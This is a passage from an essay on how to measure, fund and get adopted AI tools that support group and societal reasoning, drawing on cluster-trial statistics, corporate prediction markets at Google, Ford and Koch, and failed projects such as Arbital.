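The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each arm then needs about 760 people, or 39 groups. Surveying more people in each group helps only up to a point. With 1,000 people in each town and the same correlation, each arm would still need about 20 towns.

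A small number of groups can also end up unbalanced by chance. In one of the Kenyan clinics, 329 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and only 24 saw one without it. The adjusted result accounts for which clinic each patient visited, which may be why it favoured the AI when the raw failure rates didn't.

The formula applies when researchers score each member separately. If the outcome is a single group decision, such as the quality of a council's final plan, each council counts as one observation. A trial with 39 councils in each arm could then reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.63 standard deviations or more. Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same councils by giving each council several decisions or by testing what each member understood.

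Users' understanding is worth testing separately. Guan and Rieh want researchers to judge tools for teams by whether members can explain how they reached their conclusion, as well as by the quality of the output. A tester could ask each councillor privately for the main reason behind the plan and the strongest objection to it, or give the council's notes to a newcomer and see whether she can continue the work. Cheng and Houben suspect that people come to rely too heavily on AI when its early results are good, so a trial should last long enough for the tool to make some mistakes.

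There is much less evidence on groups than on individuals. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants got personalised replies from a chatbot. On average, their ratings of true and false statements moved 0.35 points towards accuracy, compared with 0.1 in the control group. They were also more likely to say they felt better informed. More accurate beliefs are a good sign, but the result doesn't show whether a group would make better decisions together.

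### Measuring a whole society

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to use a tool, so they have to rely on proxies. These are measures that should rise if a society reasons better, but each can also rise for other reasons.

| Proxy | How to measure it in the fluoride dispute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factual beliefs | The share of residents on each side who know the dose in the toxicology review | Both sides can share the same mistake |
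| Speed of correction | Days between a false leaflet and a correction that most of its readers have seen | A tool can raise its average by correcting easy claims |
| Accuracy of institutions' forecasts | The gap between the health department's forecasts of tooth decay and later surveys | Forecasts look better in years when little changes |

Comparing a proxy before and after a tool's launch isn't enough to measure the tool's effect, because other things change too. Suppose the share of residents who know the dose rises from 20% to 35% in the year after a town gets the tool. If it rises from 20% to 30% in a similar town without the tool, the tool probably accounts for about 5 points of the rise, not 15. This assumes that both towns would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and researchers can check whether they did in earlier years.

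A platform can make such comparisons using its own records. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning site over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared problems that were more and less susceptible to AI help, and supervised work with unsupervised work, without assigning students to use AI. They concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. This method covers far more people and a much longer period than the randomised trials, but it works only if nothing else affected the susceptible problems differently.

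Platforms can get stronger evidence by launching a feature in stages and choosing at random which towns get it first. The towns still waiting serve as the control group, and every town eventually gets the feature. Before the launch, the company has to agree to follow the random order and to publish the results even if they are disappointing.

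## Funding the tools and getting them used

A company can launch a tool in stages only if someone pays for it and people want to use it. Good test results haven't guaranteed funding or users. Companies have shut down prediction markets that beat their own experts, and a website for explaining difficult ideas failed for lack of writers.

### Accurate markets that companies closed

*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than two dozen large organisations that have run internal prediction markets, including Boeing, Goldman Sachs and Microsoft. Employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest such markets and compared their forecasts with those of in-house experts.

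| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news and fun questions | Weekly sales and new car features | Commodity prices, the economy and politics |
| Average squared error, compared with experts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower (sales only) | 8% to 9% lower |

Ford's market faced the strongest competition, because the company employed professional forecasters. But the comparison covered only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and the difference could be due to chance. At Google and Koch, the experts only chose the ranges or thresholds for each question, perhaps without much effort.

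Accuracy doesn't seem to have decided which prediction markets lasted. Koch's market improved the least on its experts' forecasts, yet it was still running in 2013 after five years, while Google closed its market in 2011. A senior manager at Koch had started the market and invited 58 hand-picked employees, 57 of whom took part. They bet on outside events, so a bad forecast seldom embarrassed a colleague. Ford's markets on car features were its least accurate, but Ford said that trading in them had helped persuade it to drop an in-car vacuum cleaner.

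Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have been protecting themselves, but they could have had better reasons. If they already knew about the trouble, mainly the staff would have learned from the market, and optimism may help them work. A forecast of failure can also count as inside information, which would force the company to restrict employees' share trading or warn investors early. For this reason, Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue.

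Forecasts of failure can also help. Google had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for six quarters in a row, and its internal prediction market showed very low odds of success. One of the company's leaders brought up the forecast at a staff meeting, changed the plan, and filled the post that quarter.

In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second market, gives another reason the first one closed. He says its founders treated the internal version as a trial for a public product. US gambling law stood in the way, and Google's lobbying for an exemption lost momentum after the 2008 financial crisis. Yagudin and colleagues say the first market ended because its main advocates left. Both accounts could be right, since most of the team moved on while the public launch was stalled.

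Schwarz launched the second market, Gleangen, in 2020. By late 2022, 15,000 employees had placed a bet, but he still struggled to get managers to use the results. He offered Gleangen to the teams that forecast how many computers Google's data centres would need, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of their managers agreed that it would improve accuracy. But the managers' own bosses rewarded them for a process that was transparent and easy to adjust, and hundreds of people depended on the existing process.

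Schwarz also ran a contest on language models six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, asking employees on Gleangen when Google would add them to Gmail. After ChatGPT appeared, he realised that executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would add them to Outlook.

### Argument maps and an unfinished encyclopedia

Argument-mapping software has succeeded only on a small scale. An environmental group at Southern California Edison, an electricity company, used a successor to gIBIS for about ten years, but the group still depended on a trained facilitator.

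In the late 2010s, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called CREATE that paid four university teams to build software for structured group analysis. The team at Monash University in Australia reported that groups using its system wrote much better answers to test problems than individuals using ordinary software. That comparison can't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of working in a group, and because the participants were volunteers, it doesn't show whether busy analysts would choose to use the system. A team at the University of Melbourne included Tim van Gelder, who had created the argument-mapping program Rationale, but its system didn't require argument maps. People could write rival reports in ordinary prose and rate one another's work.

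Arbital was a more ambitious attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, designed it as a better Wikipedia, and a programmer started building it in 2015. The software was meant to choose a sequence of pages to suit what each reader already knew, and later to host debates and rate their quality. Two more people joined in 2016, and investors put in $300,000.

Arbital's team started with mathematics. People told them they would love a site with intuitive explanations, but hardly any were willing to write them. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The developers spent months adjusting the software that put pages in order, but with only about 30 pages they couldn't tell how well it worked.

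Arbital's team then switched to debates, where readers could give a probability for each claim. Bloggers were mildly supportive, but few would put in the effort. Two of the team left in early 2017, and the programmer gave up by the end of that year. He concluded that he should have looked for users much sooner and improved something they already did, such as blogging. Some early visitors replied that the site had done little to attract writers and had seemed closed to outsiders. If they are right, Arbital's failure is weaker evidence that people won't write explanations.

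### Why good tools go unused

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that corporate prediction markets fail to catch on than about any particular reason. The cases still show which explanations apply where and what AI is likely to change.

*Effort now for a benefit later* explains Arbital and the argument maps well, because someone has to write or classify before anyone gains. It fits Google's markets less well, because thousands of employees enjoyed betting. The organisers still had tedious work to do, though, and Schwarz wrote, bet on and settled more than a thousand markets while doing another job. AI can now do most of the drafting, but a person still has to check the result, and readers still have to want it.

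*Benefits that go to other people* were also a problem for Arbital. Its writers had few readers to thank them, whereas people who answer questions on a maths forum hear from those they helped. Koch didn't pay its forecasters but publicised the best ones, and almost everyone it invited took part. So people will do work that mostly helps others if someone they care about notices.

Developers face a similar problem. Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen argued in a 2019 essay that new tools for thought cost a lot to invent and little to copy, so companies invest too little in inventing them. AI makes both inventing and copying cheaper. A start-up that spends a year finding the best way to display an argument could see a rival copy the display within days.

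*Threats to status* could explain the four closures. When Schwarz offered a prediction market to Waymo, the self-driving car company, an executive said it would help share safety figures across the company, but that his division was trying to restrict those figures. *Prediction Market Quotes*, by Robin Hanson, who has promoted such markets since 1990, collects remarks from senior people. One compared the markets to a precocious child who keeps talking about the elephants in the room.

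An executive can consult an AI forecaster in private, without the embarrassment of a market price on the company's home page. But a market can collect what the staff know, for example that a project is three months late, and a model given only public news lacks that information. If the company gave the model its internal documents, the model might predict failures as bluntly as the market did, and managers could switch it off just as easily.

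*Poor fit with existing work* best explains the data-centre forecasts. Gleangen offered those managers accuracy, but they needed a process that hundreds of people could follow and adjust. Yagudin and colleagues add that a question is useful only if employees know something about it, management is unsure what to do, and the outcome is clear enough to settle. AI can suggest many more questions, but someone still has to find out which ones a manager would act on.

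The most discouraging explanation for why tools go unused may be that their benefits are too small to notice, because this applies even to tools that work. Suppose a council makes ten major decisions a year, six of which turn out well on average, and a tool raises that to 7.2, a 20% improvement. Because results vary by chance, the first year with the tool would look no better than the year before more than a third of the time. A councillor who judged the tool by those results could reasonably cancel it.

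Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread because AI is habitually scored with numbers and because its advantage should eventually be large. These reasons mostly address the last explanation, and neither deals with status or fit. Google's data-centre managers turned down the new forecasts even though they already worked with numbers and mostly believed the forecasts would be better.

### Who pays for the work

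Much of the money for new reasoning tools comes from a few funders who worry about advanced AI. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. Fellows could share an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and would present their work to possible funders at the end. The foundation said it might keep supporting some projects or help turn them into organisations. Fellows can build a prototype and show it to a few people in 12 weeks, but they probably can't find out whether those people keep using it.

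Larger grants came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its call for proposals, which closed in early February 2026, offered $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. One part covered AI for forecasting, including models that explain the reasoning behind a forecast. The other covered sound reasoning, with funding for research on when models help their users think clearly and for tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers.

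The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, gives out about $3 million a year in grants of $10,000 to $100,000, according to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs. "Science and epistemics" is one of seven areas it funds, along with others such as brain-computer interfaces and longevity, and the larger grants tend to go to AI safety and security. Grantees can also get computing power and office space in Berlin or San Francisco. In 2025, the Cosmos Institute, which promotes AI that supports independent thinking, and FIRE, a US free-speech group, announced $1 million in grants for truth-seeking AI.

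Forethought mostly supplies ideas, including tool designs that builders in this field can use. One builder, Elicit, left the charity Ought to become a company in 2023 and raised $22 million from investors in early 2025, far more than any of these grants. Another, the Society Library, is a US non-profit that maps public disputes, including the one over closing California's last nuclear power station. This work is useful to the public but hard to sell, so the group needs donors.

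These programmes mostly pay for research and building, which AI is making cheaper. The remaining costs are the ones Schwarz encountered: finding out what managers need, writing questions for them, and maintaining the tool for years. Hewlett-Packard's prediction market seems to have ended when its academic partners finished their project. A funder could make this less likely by paying for a year of support after the prototype works and making the second half of the grant depend on whether people still use the tool.

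### Choosing a home

The organisation that runs a tool decides who can pay for it, whom it reaches and what will tempt it to go wrong.

| Home | Money | Reach | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Customers and investors | People who can pay | Pleasing the buyer and hiding the method |
| Charity | Grants, which run out | Small, unless a bigger organisation adopts the tool | Building what funders like |
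| Government | Taxes, often after a slow purchase | Officials, and sometimes every resident | Burying results that embarrass those in power |
| Social media platform | Advertising or subscriptions | All its users, who don't have to install anything | Keeping users happy and obeying the owner |
| AI company | Large budgets and the newest models | All its chatbot users | Avoiding answers that hurt its own business |

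Because Community Notes is built into X, it reaches people who would never install a fact-checker, but X's owner could change or close it. Elicit has raised money to improve its tool for researchers, who have budgets and need such a tool regularly. A tool to help a council with a fluoride dispute would have no such market, since the town might vote on fluoride only once in ten years.

Finnveden would have some of the work done inside AI companies, partly because builders there can plan around unreleased models. As a compromise, he also suggests that an outside group consult a company's staff early, so that the staff are ready to take over if the group can't keep up. Schwarz reports that Anthropic announced an internal prediction market in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers".

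Managers can ignore an adviser inside an AI company, just as managers closed or limited the four markets. They would have the strongest reason to ignore it when it warned against a major project, which is also when its advice would matter most. A company can make the adviser harder to ignore by promising in advance to show its board every forecast on a fixed list of questions. Outside organizations should evaluate AI companies' models, and a charity suits this work because it doesn't need millions of users.

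Two organizations can also share responsibility for a tool. A company could run the fluoride tool and sell it to councils, while a charity keeps the secret test questions and the public list of errors. If the company started slanting the tool's answers, the charity would have the evidence and wouldn't lose sales by publishing it.

### One group, one task

Bo Cowgill, who co-founded Google's first prediction market, told Schwarz that the team should have sold it to decision-makers one at a time, with "lots of consulting" for each. Arbital's programmer reached a similar conclusion after building features for years with hardly any users to test them.

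A reasoning tool's first users should be a small group with a deadline, such as the clerks of six towns that will vote on fluoride this year. The builder should start with one task, such as checking whether the studies cited in each leaflet support its claims. She can check the first few leaflets by hand with an ordinary chatbot while a clerk watches. This may show that the clerk needs only a marked-up leaflet to paste into her briefing, not another website. The clerk should see the results before anyone else so that she can fix any mistakes before they become public.

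The builder also needs to know whether the tool can cover its costs. Suppose it saves each town's clerk six hours on a monthly briefing, but she spends one hour checking the result. If her time is worth $40 an hour and computing costs $20 a month, the net saving is $180 a month, or $2,160 a year. Even if every town paid the whole saving, it would take about 70 towns to support one developer who costs $150,000 a year. A $100,000 grant would cover that developer for eight months, which is little time to find 70 customers. This may be why many useful tools for small public bodies never get beyond a prototype.

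Once the six clerks rely on the tool, it will probably be easier to offer it to other towns for the same task than to add new tasks for the first six. The tests still apply, and clerks can recommend the tool to one another. The builder can add new tasks later, starting with ones the clerks ask for. Before expanding, she can switch the tool off for a month outside voting season, after warning the clerks. If nobody asks for it back, she should find out what the clerks went back to doing and why they preferred it.
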